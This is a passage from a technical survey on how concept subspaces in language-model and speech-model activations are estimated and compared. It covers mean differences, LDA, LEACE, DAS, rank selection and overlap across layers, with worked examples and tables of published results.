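The simplest estimators use class averages. One stacks them, subtracts their common mean and takes principal components. Another computes the covariance between the activations and the labels, with each label written as a list that has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If class c makes up a share π_c of the examples, its column of this covariance matrix is

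π_c(μ_c − μ)

where μ_c is the average activation for the class and μ is the overall average. Both estimators therefore span the same subspace when we keep every component. They can differ after truncation, because the covariance gives common classes more weight. With two classes, both return the line along the mean difference, Δμ = μ_1 − μ_0.

These estimators don't account for how much activations vary within a class, and they pick up any property that is more common in one class than another. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women and most of the surgeons are men, the difference between the two professions points partly along the gender direction.

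Matched prompts that differ only in the concept reduce this problem, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two prompts share. The researcher then takes the principal components of the differences, sometimes after removing other variance, such as directions tied to a model's decision to refuse. If δ is the difference for one pair, then

E[δδᵀ] = ΔμΔμᵀ + Cov(δ)

The leading component follows the average difference Δμ only if Δμ is large compared with the variation between pairs. Suppose Δμ is (2, 0) and the differences vary only along the second axis, with variance 5. The mean squared difference is then 4 along the first axis and 5 along the second, so the leading component is the second axis, even though the concept's average effect is entirely along the first. Centring the differences first makes this worse because it removes Δμ.

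*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compares mean differences with the first principal component of the activations from the same 50 prompt pairs. Across five traits and two models, the cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the closest match was the pair at −0.54, with an overlap (squared cosine) of 0.29. Adding either vector to the activations had similar effects on the generated text, which Venkatesh and Kurapath take as evidence that behaviour does not single out one direction. But two weak interventions would also have similar effects, and that may be the simplest explanation for the pair at −0.54, whose vectors pointed in partly opposite directions.

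### Directions that separate the classes

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. For two classes with within-class covariance Σ_W and a difference in averages Δμ, the direction is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. LDA gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary a lot, even if the averages are far apart along them.

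According to a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the LDA direction matches Δμ only if Δμ is an eigenvector of the within-class scatter. The lemma also shows that the cosine between the two directions is at least 1/κ, where κ is the scatter's condition number. The exact minimum is 2√κ/(1 + κ). For within-class standard deviations of 3 and 1, κ is 9 and the minimum cosine is 0.6, which corresponds to the 53° angle between the difference and the weights in the earlier two-axis example. With κ = 10,000, the two directions can be 89° apart.

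Logistic regression fits weights that turn activations into class probabilities, and the concept subspace is the span of those weights. If the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression and LDA have the same ideal direction. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that replacing one method's direction with the other's as a reference changed the fit of its main regression by less than 1%. Its tasks were all easy, balanced and binary. It also compared directions with a cosine weighted by the activation covariance, so ordinary angles could differ more.

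Regularisation also changes the direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate of Σ_W has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker used

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

which approaches the direction of Δμ as λ grows. They measured how well each direction ranked examples with the concept above examples without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.96 to 0.98, with λ near the average within-class variance per dimension. The plain mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. But when the researchers added the directions to the activations, and compared them at equal disruption to unrelated text, the most effective ones lay closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did.

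The two kinds of direction are linked. The total covariance is Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of examples in one class. Multiplying the unregularised LDA direction by it gives

Σ_hΣ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)Δμ

The bracket is a number, so the result points along Δμ. With many classes, the same multiplication turns the LDA subspace into the span of the centred class averages. If a mean-based subspace and an LDA subspace still disagree after this conversion, regularisation, truncation or noise is causing the disagreement, rather than the difference between averages and readouts.

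Estimators also differ in reliability. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated concept directions from separate halves of a set of topics. In one comparison on English text, agreement between the two halves' directions was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for logistic-regression weights. Each estimator therefore needs its own reliability ceiling.

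### LEACE returns two subspaces

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for removing a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it. Let W be the whitening matrix, and let Σ_XZ be the covariance between activations and labels. The columns of U are the left singular vectors of WΣ_XZ with nonzero singular values. The concept's component of an activation x is Px, with

P = W⁻¹UUᵀW

and erasure replaces x with x − Px. P is a projection, since P² = P, but it is generally oblique: it moves points onto the subspace at a slant, whereas UUᵀ moves them at right angles. An oblique projection determines two different subspaces of equal rank:

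- Its image contains all the vectors Px. Here it is W⁻¹ times the span of WΣ_XZ, which is the span of Σ_XZ. This is exactly the subspace of centred class averages.
- The orthogonal complement of its kernel contains the directions along which P reads the activation. Here it is the span of W²Σ_XZ = Σ_h⁻¹Σ_XZ, which is the LDA subspace.

In the two-axis example, Δμ is (3, 1) and the LDA direction is proportional to (1, 3), so

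P = [0.5 1.5; 0.17 0.5]

The image is the line along (3, 1), and the orthogonal complement of the kernel is the line along (1, 3). Two researchers can reach different conclusions from the same matrices if one compares images across layers and the other compares complements of kernels. Comparing an image with the complement of a kernel gives an overlap of 0.36 even within a single layer. A paper that reports angles between "LEACE subspaces" therefore has to state which subspace it used. The left singular vectors of P with nonzero singular values span the image, and the matching right singular vectors span the complement of the kernel. A singular value above 1 means the projection is oblique.

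### Subspaces trained on behaviour

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses a subspace by its effect on the model's output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a hypothesis about the computation, written as a simple program, and then:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
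2. Rotate both activations with an orthogonal matrix, replace k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with what the program returns when the concept takes its value from the source input.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to improve the match, leaving the network's weights fixed.

The k rotated coordinates define the subspace. *MIB* (2025) notes that learning k orthogonal vectors is enough, and the researcher chooses k. DAS tends to find directions that can change the output, even if activations barely vary along them, and it can miss a copy of the concept that later layers don't use.

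Subspaces of different ranks can score well on the same task. Geiger and colleagues studied a network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. They matched coordinates of a 16-neuron layer to the program's two intermediate variables, and reached 97% agreement with the program using two coordinates per variable and 100% using eight. They also applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance on the task. Agreement rose above chance once the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger layer has more random structure to search, so an untrained network of the same size is a useful control.

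Two orthogonal subspaces can pass the same causal test. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) construct a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes the output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. Swapping the third coordinate between two inputs swaps their outputs. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect, because variation in the first coordinate, which the output ignores, moves the second coordinate away from its usual value of zero. An estimator based on averages would return (1, 0, 1)/√2, which is 45° from the third coordinate axis and 60° from (1, 1, 0)/√2.

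In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside an MLP to switch which of two names the model would predict. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although swapping the MLP's whole activation had almost no effect. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction trained in the residual stream, removing the equivalent part lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that residual-stream subspaces are less prone to this problem.

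### Subspaces found without labels

With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can take the span of the latents that respond to a concept. The resulting subspace depends on which latents the researcher selects and how finely the autoencoder has split the concept.

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space instead. They rotate it, cut it into blocks of coordinates, and adjust the rotation so that each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour within every block. They then merge blocks that still share too much information. The idea is that a variable with a few mutually exclusive values, such as the previous word, produces tight clusters when a block contains only that variable.

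They tested the blocks on five pieces of information whose roles in GPT-2 small were known from earlier work. They patched one block at a time and scored how concentrated each piece was among the blocks, where 0 means every block had an equal effect. The average score was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for clusters of autoencoder latents, and 0.21 for random blocks.

The blocks are orthogonal by construction, so zero overlap between two of them at one layer is not evidence that the model separates two concepts. The same applies to DAS when it learns subspaces for two variables within one rotation.

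### Why a concept can have several subspaces

Suppose a network stores a concept's value z twice, so that the activation is (z, z). One probe can read z perfectly from the first coordinate and another from the second, even though their directions are 90° apart. Deleting the first coordinate leaves z readable from the second, so a probe's success does not show that its subspace contains all of the concept.

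For a given set of activations and labels, the smallest subspace that must be removed to hide a concept from every linear classifier is unique, whereas many subspaces can be good enough to read the concept from. *LEACE* proved that a linear map hides the concept from all such classifiers if and only if its kernel contains the span of Σ_XZ. In the example, that span is the line along (1, 1), and removing it leaves only the difference between the coordinates, which is always zero.

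### Containment and disentanglement

Naowarat and colleagues measured what this means in practice for five estimators and a random baseline. They evaluate a concept subspace by training linear classifiers on activations projected into it, and on what is left after removing it:

- Retention is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy for the concept outside it.
- Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside it.
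- Interference is the error rate for the second concept outside it.

High retention with low leakage means the subspace contains the concept, and high purity with low interference means the concept is disentangled from the other one. The researchers estimated subspaces, trained classifiers and tested them on three separate datasets.

The text experiment used BERT, an older language model, and the biographies from the first section, which cover two genders and 28 professions. The table gives percentages, and gender is the second concept in its last two columns.

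| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Class averages | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Label covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
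| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Theoretical best | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The logistic-regression and LEACE subspaces have the same gender retention, but leakage is 98.7% for logistic regression and 58.6% for LEACE. Removing the logistic-regression subspace leaves gender almost perfectly readable, so BERT must represent gender redundantly. Naowarat and colleagues warn that conclusions about a concept's structure may hold for one high-retention subspace but not another.

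LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and it matches label covariance on leakage and interference to within 0.1 points. This is because classifiers trained on Px, where P is LEACE's projection, can use only the LDA readouts, while those trained on x − Px can use only directions orthogonal to the class-average subspace. LEACE and label covariance project onto the same subspace, so every principal angle between their images would be zero. LEACE's higher profession retention, 76.0% against 72.0% for label covariance, therefore comes from how it projects onto that subspace.

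The estimator also determines whether the profession subspace seems to contain gender. Inside the class-average subspace, a classifier gets gender wrong only 0.8% of the time, compared with 26.6% inside the LDA subspace. This is probably because some professions in the data have far more women than others, which moves their averages along the gender direction. LDA discounts that direction because gender also varies within professions. The one-dimensional LEACE gender subspace revealed almost nothing about profession, so disentanglement is not symmetric.

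For speech, the researchers used layer 11 of HuBERT, a 768-dimensional model trained on unlabelled recordings, and compared 39 phones (units of speech sound) with speaker identity. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers, then trained and tested classifiers on 40 others, with the same phones in both sets. Phone retention was 87.0% with logistic regression and 82.6% with LEACE, compared with 87.8% in the full space. Phone leakage was again far higher with logistic regression (85.6%) than with LEACE (29.6%).

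No estimator found a speaker subspace that worked well for the new speakers. Classifiers using the full space identified them with 79.9% accuracy, but retention was at most 48.9%, and leakage never fell below 54.3%. LEACE guarantees no leakage only on the data used to fit it. When the researchers estimated the subspace from the same data that trained the classifiers, leakage fell to 2.7%, the accuracy expected from always guessing the most common speaker. The original subspace evidently captured what distinguishes 40 particular people rather than speaker identity in general.

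The researchers then estimated LEACE speaker subspaces from 1,172 speakers and increased the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity (phone error inside) | Interference (phone error outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

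At 700 dimensions, the subspace contains almost all the speaker information, but phones can be decoded from it nearly as well as from the full space. Principal angles would also be of little use at that size, since two unrelated 700-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.91.

### Separating a change of representation from a change of estimator

Comparisons between layers should use the same estimator, as Feucht and colleagues did when they trained DAS subspaces for each task and variable before measuring their overlap. The settings have to match too, but a fixed λ regularises later layers less because activations grow through the network. Sadeghi and Becker expressed λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance, which was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

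A split-half comparison between layers A and B with a single estimator cannot show whether a low overlap depends on the method. It is better to run the comparison twice at the same rank, using two different kinds of estimator, such as class averages and regularised LDA. Each estimator then has its own ceilings and its own overlap between the layers. Comparing the two estimators' subspaces at the same layer shows how much they differ because of the method alone.

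If the ceilings are high, the overlaps between the layers have different explanations:

| Class averages, A against B | LDA, A against B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling | No detectable change |
| Near the ceiling | Well below it | The averages kept their directions, but variation within the classes changed |
| Well below it | Near the ceiling | The averages moved along directions that LDA discounts |
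| Well below it | Well below it | The change does not depend on the choice between these estimators |

The case in the second row can occur even in two dimensions. If Δμ is (3, 1) at both layers, and the within-class standard deviations are 3 and 1 at layer A and 1 and 3 at layer B, the overlap between the layers is 1 for class averages but only 0.12 for LDA.

Two classifier tests can then show whether the difference matters. The first removes A's class-average subspace from the activations at B and trains a new classifier on what remains. If that classifier does no better than guessing the most common class, A's subspace contains the class-average differences at B, and any remaining disagreement between readouts reflects non-uniqueness. The second tests whether the concept can be read at B from A's subspace. It trains a classifier on B's activations projected into that subspace and compares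 it with one trained on a random subspace of the same rank. The random control is essential because in a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, random subspaces gave 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full space.

For concepts with an open-ended set of values, such as speaker identity, the two halves of the data should also contain different values. If the same 40 people appear in both halves, a high ceiling shows only that the subspace is reliable for those people.

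## How the chosen rank changes the answer

Most estimators return a list of directions in order of importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. That decision alone can change the projection overlap between the same two layers from 1 to 0.1, or from 0 to 0.9.

### Two directions shared, or all but two

Suppose two layers share their two leading directions, and every further direction at one layer is orthogonal to every direction at the other. For any rank k of 2 or more, the squared cosines add up to 2, so the overlap is 2/k, while the smallest angle stays at 0°.

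Now suppose the two leading directions at each layer are orthogonal to every direction at the other, but all the later directions are the same at both. The overlap is (k − 2)/k, which rises with rank. This can happen when the later directions are generic high-variance directions that would appear in almost any data from the model.

| Rank | Only the two leading directions shared | Everything except the two leading directions shared |
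|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

At rank 4, even the full list of angles is the same in both cases (0°, 0°, 90° and 90°). Varying the rank distinguishes them, because the undivided sum of squared cosines stays at 2 in one case and grows by 1 with each added direction in the other.

Real directions are never exactly orthogonal. If the unshared directions are random and the space has 4,096 dimensions, the overlap falls to a minimum of about 0.04 near rank 90, then rises again because larger subspaces overlap more by chance.

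The overlap between two changes to a model's weights can also fall as more directions are included. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a way to fine-tune a model by training a low-rank change to each weight matrix. The paper compares changes from two training runs of GPT-3, one at rank 8 and one at rank 64, by measuring the overlap between the leading i directions of one change and the leading j directions of the other. The top directions overlapped by more than 0.5, but the others did not match. Rank 1 was also nearly enough for a language-inference benchmark, where changing two types of attention matrix gave 91.3% accuracy at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64.

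*QuanTA* (2024) uses the same kind of map to judge how many directions a task needs. If only the leading directions match between two runs, a low rank is enough. If all of them match, the task needs a high rank. For activations, a match that extends to high ranks is weaker evidence that a high rank is needed, because generic directions would also produce it.

### Rules for choosing a rank

| Rule | Directions it keeps | Main bias |
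|---|---|---|
| Classes minus one | The full span of the class averages | Too many when the concept is simpler than its labels |
| Share of variance | Enough to reach, say, 90% | Follows whatever is largest, including noise |
| Permutation threshold | Those stronger than in shuffled data | Depends on sample size and on what the researcher shuffles |
| Cross-validation | Those that help on held-out data | Drops weak directions, and can keep generic ones |
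| Behavioural effect | Those that change the output when removed | Misses directions the tested behaviour does not use |

Setting the rank to the number of classes minus one gives every layer the same rank. But seven weekdays then yield six directions, even if the days lie almost entirely in one plane. If the other four directions at each layer are noise, two layers with the same weekday plane have an overlap of only 0.33.

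Choosing the rank by **share of variance** means keeping enough components to reach a set percentage, such as 90%. This works best on class averages, where most of the noise has cancelled. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) keeps one or two components for each of two quantities in image-recognition networks, and these captured over 90% of the variance among the averages in most training states. On raw activations, the same rule can give a rank that is far too high. Suppose a concept has variances of 5 and 3 along two directions, and noise adds 0.01 in each of 4,096 directions. The concept's variance totals 8 and the noise totals about 41, so a 90% rule keeps about 3,600 directions.

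A rule that keeps the fewest components holding 90% of the total squared length can also return a single direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies the extremely long activations that many language models give the first token in their middle layers. If that activation has squared length M and the other tokens' squared lengths add up to R, the top component holds at least M/(M + R) of the total. This is at least 95% when the first token's activation is 100 times as long as each of 500 others. The 90% rule, applied to all tokens without centring, would then keep one direction in the middle layers and many more in other layers. Excluding the first token removes most of this problem.

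Parallel analysis, the standard way to choose the rank with a permutation threshold, shuffles each coordinate separately across examples, which destroys the correlations between coordinates but keeps their variances. It keeps the first component if its singular value exceeds a chosen percentile of those from the shuffled data, then tests the second, and stops at the first failure. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that under certain conditions this finds the large components but not the smaller ones. Strong components can also raise the noise level in the shuffled data and hide weaker ones. The method can also keep too many components. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites simulations on small datasets in which about 65% of the method's errors were overestimates.

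For concept subspaces, what is shuffled matters more. Generic high-variance directions usually involve correlations between many coordinates, so they pass parallel analysis easily. Shuffling the labels, as Kumar and colleagues did, leaves those correlations in place, so it tests whether a direction distinguishes the concept's values. With either method, more data lets weaker directions pass, so two concepts can get different ranks simply because one has more examples.

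Dixon, Merrick and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1*, recorded neurons in monkeys that reached with either arm. They used cross-validation to find the number of components that best reconstructed held-out activity. This number ranged from about three to five across arms and phases of the task, and they then used four for every comparison. Choosing the rank by reconstruction favors any direction that helps predict activity, whether or not it relates to the concept.

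*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) scores how well a subspace of a language model's activations predicts brain recordings. Its "saturation rank" is the smallest rank at which prediction reaches 99% of its maximum at several points across the distribution of recording targets. This bases the rank on the prediction being studied, but it can discard a real direction that adds less than 1% of the maximum.

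A third option is to keep the directions that two halves of the data agree on. Chandak and Yun (2026), in *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, fix a generous rank D for a reference subspace from one half, and compare it with subspaces of increasing rank k from the other half. They minimise

D + k − 2Σcos²θ_i

The reference must be fixed because, if both subspaces had rank k, the distance would always be smallest at k = 0. With a fixed reference, each added direction adds 1 to the distance and subtracts twice the share of its squared length that lies inside the reference. With well-separated components, the rule therefore keeps a direction only if that share exceeds one half.

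This rule tends to keep too few directions. In the one-component noise model from the section on sampling noise, reaching a share of one half requires the estimate from each half of the data to have a squared cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. For a signal five times the noise variance in 4,096 dimensions, that takes about 2,500 examples in each half, although the direction becomes detectable at about 160. In one of Chandak and Yun's simulations, the rule kept 12 of 15 true directions, and a variant based on unsquared cosines kept 14. They show how to correct for this by reducing the penalty per direction, and prove that splitting the data into equal halves gives the best agreement.

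**Behavioural effect.** *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* chose rank 2 after removing subspaces of different ranks from Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the average change in the model's preference between refusing and complying:

| Rank removed | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

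The third direction did not increase the effect on the category it came from, but it did increase the effect on the others. The researchers suggest that it may carry variance the categories share, which would be the generic case again. Rank 1 is the most selective and rank 2 has the largest intended effect, so the best rank depends on the criterion. The sweep covered only one model and layer, and the effect on other categories is what the study set out to explain.

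*Keep It CALM* found a similar drawback in text encoders for image generators. Raising the rank of a subspace fitted to several unsafe categories did not close the gap in coverage for categories left out of the fit, and it disturbed harmless phrases about subjects such as medical emergencies and combat sports.

The rank is an uncertain estimate whichever rule is used to choose it. *Confidence Intervals for the Number of Components in Factor Analysis* (2022) measures that uncertainty by repeating the estimate on subsamples.

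### Different ranks at different layers

Suppose a concept occupies the same two directions at every layer, but the rule keeps two directions in early layers and 20 in late ones, with the extra 18 different at each layer. Projection overlap, which divides by the smaller rank, is 1 between two early layers, 1 between an early and a late layer, and 0.1 between two late layers. A heat map of these values would wrongly suggest that the concept's directions change from one late layer to the next.

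Formulas that penalise unequal ranks introduce a different error. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) divides by the average rank, which would lower the score between an early and a late layer to 0.18. Chandak and Yun use the squared distance between projectors, which would be 18 for those two layers but only 4 for two completely orthogonal planes.

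The simplest remedy is to use the same rank for every layer. Dixon and colleagues used one rank across task phases, and *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* fixes the ranks across each network's training states. A common rank may include noise at one layer or omit a direction at another, but it keeps a change in rank from looking like a change in the concept.

### Cuts through tied eigenvalues

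Even when both subspaces have the same rank, the cutoff can fall between two nearly equal eigenvalues, and the small eigengap makes the subspace unstable. For example, if the weekdays form an evenly spaced ring in the same plane at two layers, keeping only one component at each layer can give any overlap from 0 to 1.

We can calculate the average effect if each layer orients the tied directions at random. Suppose two layers have the same six-dimensional subspace, with two clearly separated directions followed by four of equal variance. Keeping j of the four tied directions adds j²/4 to the sum of squared cosines on average, so the expected overlap is (2 + j²/4)/(2 + j):

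| Rank | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overlap | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |

A dip in overlap that recovers at the end of a group of similar eigenvalues therefore suggests a badly placed cut. Keeping the whole group or none of it avoids this.

### Language subspaces from rank 1 to rank 100

Earlier work had tried to improve multilingual reasoning by suppressing subspaces meant to represent the language of a text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of such subspaces. They used mathematics problems in eleven languages: 7,500 from the MATH dataset, machine-translated from English into the other ten, and 250 from MGSM, which has professional translations. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

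They used two estimators:

- MEAN-SVD averages the activations for each language and keeps the leading directions that distinguish the averages. With eleven languages, its rank is at most ten.
- DIFFPCA subtracts each problem's average over its translations, scales the remainders to equal length and takes their principal components. Its rank can exceed ten.

Let v be the difference between the activations for two translations of the same problem. The study measured capture, ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖², averaged over problems and all 55 pairs of languages. Capture is the projection overlap between a subspace and the line along v, so it measures how well the subspace covers translation differences, not how similar the language subspaces of two layers are.

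At rank 10, capture fell through the middle layers and rose again towards the output in all four models. It was lowest 51% to 67% of the way through the network. For each model and dataset, capture was lowest at the same layer with both estimators. The table gives these lowest values in percent.

| Model | MATH, MEAN-SVD | MATH, DIFFPCA | MGSM, MEAN-SVD | MGSM, DIFFPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 47.9 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
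| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 60.8 | 44.8 | 46.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.9 | 49.4 | 24.0 | 29.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 41.5 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 39.5 |

Because every subspace was fitted on MATH, over half of the translation differences in MGSM lay outside either rank-10 subspace at these layers. The MATH test used separate problems from those used for fitting.

The top ten principal components of all the activations, a control that uses no language labels, captured 26.5% of the MGSM differences in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM, more than MEAN-SVD did. DIFFPCA captured more than this control in all four models, but by only 3.1 points in R1-Distill and 4.9 in GLM. Translation differences therefore lie largely along directions in which activations vary anyway, and most of the capture does not require a subspace specific to language.

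For Qwen2.5, the study also raised the rank of DIFFPCA at the layer with the lowest MATH capture:

| Rank | Capture | Random subspace | Gain per added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.9% | 0.28% | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 56.5% | 0.56% | 0.86 points |
| 100 | 74.0% | 2.8% | 0.22 points |

Capture has to rise with rank because each subspace contains the previous one, but it falls relative to chance, from about 170 times the random value at rank 10 to 27 times at rank 100. The last 80 directions still capture about eight times as much as 80 random directions would. But eleven language averages differ along only ten directions, so much of this extra capture probably reflects how translation changes individual problems, including their wording and how they are split into tokens.

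Punglia and colleagues then removed the subspaces from the MGSM activations and tested whether linear probes could still identify the language. Probes retrained after the removal were at least 99.7% accurate at every layer, rank and strength of removal tested, including rank 100. When the rank-10 MEAN-SVD subspace was removed, the accuracy of probes trained beforehand fell to between 24% and 36% in three models but was still 94.6% in R1-Distill. Removing the unlabelled components was about as disruptive in those three models, so this drop is not specific to language either. Removing more directions did not always reduce accuracy further. In R1-Distill, the probe trained beforehand was 92.5% accurate after removal of ten DIFFPCA directions and 99.5% accurate after removal of 100.

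The retrained probes show that the subspaces do not contain all the language information in MGSM, probably in part because the dataset changed. At full rank, MEAN-SVD removes every difference between the language averages it was fitted to, and by the theorem in *LEACE* this would prevent any linear classifier from detecting the language in those same activations. The averages in MGSM must therefore differ along other directions too. Speaker subspaces failed similarly on new speakers.

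The study's interventions show that the preferred rank can depend on which behaviour is measured. Across 37 settings on Qwen2.5, a rank-10 edit at half strength gave the highest accuracy, 65.8% against 62.8% without any edit. But only 80.6% of its answers were in the language of the question, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. A rank-1 edit at full strength gave the highest share of answers that met both criteria, 64.2%. This small gain needs to be tested on new problems, because the researchers selected and evaluated the edit on the same ones. Switching the prompt's worked examples to English, without editing the activations, also raised accuracy in all four models, but far fewer answers matched the question's language.

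### Overlap as a curve over rank

Since no rule suits every concept, it is better to report overlap at many ranks than to defend one. For estimators that return ordered directions, this takes almost no extra computation:

1. Estimate the leading K directions at each layer, from separate halves of the data, and compute the K × K matrix UᵀV for each pair of subspaces.
2. For each rank k up to K, add up the squared entries in the top-left k × k block and divide by k. The result is the overlap at that rank.
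3. Do the same for two halves of the data at one layer, which gives the reliability ceiling at each rank.
4. Compute the chance level at each rank, from covariance-matched random subspaces, shuffled labels or matched control concepts.

Subspaces trained on behaviour, such as those from DAS, need a separate training run for each rank, because the best two-dimensional subspace may not contain the best single direction.

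The chance baseline should be calculated for the rank used, because chance can account for most of an overlap score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the span of a group of autoencoder features across training runs with different random seeds. The overlap was 0.683 in GPT-2, at rank 455, and 0.274 in Pythia 6.9B, at rank 114. But uniformly random subspaces of the same ranks would score 0.592 and 0.029. The two results are nearly equal when measured as a share of the distance from chance to 1, at 22% for GPT-2 and 25% for Pythia.

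The ceiling helps distinguish between two explanations for falling overlap. If two layers share two directions and the rest are noise, the ceiling also falls as 2/k. If each layer has further directions of its own that can be estimated reliably from the data, the ceiling stays high while the overlap falls.

| Overlap as rank grows | Ceiling | Covariance-matched chance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
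| Falls | Falls with it | Low | The extra directions are mostly noise |
| Falls | Stays high | Low | The layers share a few directions and differ in others |
| Rises | High | Rises with it | The extra directions are generic |
| Stays high | High | Low | The layers share the subspace at every rank shown |

When only one number can be shown, as in a heat map of many layers, researchers should fix a common rank before they look at the overlaps. A good choice is the largest rank at which the ceiling is high at every layer and the cut does not split a group of similar eigenvalues.

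## Evidence across layers and training stages

Two layers of one model can be compared directly because every layer adds to the same residual stream. These additions can also move a concept's subspace from one layer to the next.

### What stays and what moves between layers

Suppose a concept has two values, and let Δ_ℓ be the difference between their average activations after layer ℓ. Then

Δ_ℓ = Δ_{ℓ−1} + g_ℓ

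where g_ℓ is the difference between the layer's average outputs for the two values. If g_ℓ is zero, the direction stays exactly where it was, without any component having to copy it forward.

The direction turns whenever g_ℓ is not parallel to Δ_{ℓ−1}, and small turns add up. If the difference starts with length 1, and each of the next 15 layers adds a piece of length 0.3 in a new orthogonal direction, the cosine between the first and last directions is 1/√(1 + 15 × 0.09) = 0.65, or an angle of 49°. The original piece is still there at full length. But *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) points out that activations in most current transformers grow longer with depth, because the layers add unnormalised outputs. Growth alone doesn't change any angle, but it can reduce an early piece's share of the variance so much that an estimator drops it.

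A layer can also turn every concept at once. If we approximate its response as linear, then

h_ℓ ≈ (I + S + K)h_{ℓ−1}

where S is symmetric and K is antisymmetric (Kᵀ = −K). S stretches or shrinks activations along fixed axes, and K rotates them. In two dimensions, K = [0 −0.1; 0.1 0] turns every vector by 5.7°, so twelve such layers turn it by 69°.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that a single rotation mapped concepts' positions from layer to layer in a 12-layer model with an R² of 0.93. The rotation was fitted to token activations, not to the concepts, so overfitting to the concepts cannot explain the result. But neighbouring layers share most of their activations, so the 0.93 should be compared with the R² for no rotation. Oskin also chose a random basis for the model to use before training, and the trained model used it with no loss of quality, so training evidently leaves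 much of the choice of directions open.

A low overlap between a concept's subspaces in two layers may mean only that the whole residual stream has rotated between them, which would produce the "orthogonal but linked" pattern seen in motor cortex. To check for this, a researcher can fit a rotation between the layers on unrelated text, apply it to the first layer's concept subspace and measure the overlap again. If the overlap rises, the concept's subspace rotated with the rest of the stream. Fitting the rotation takes a lot of text, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters.

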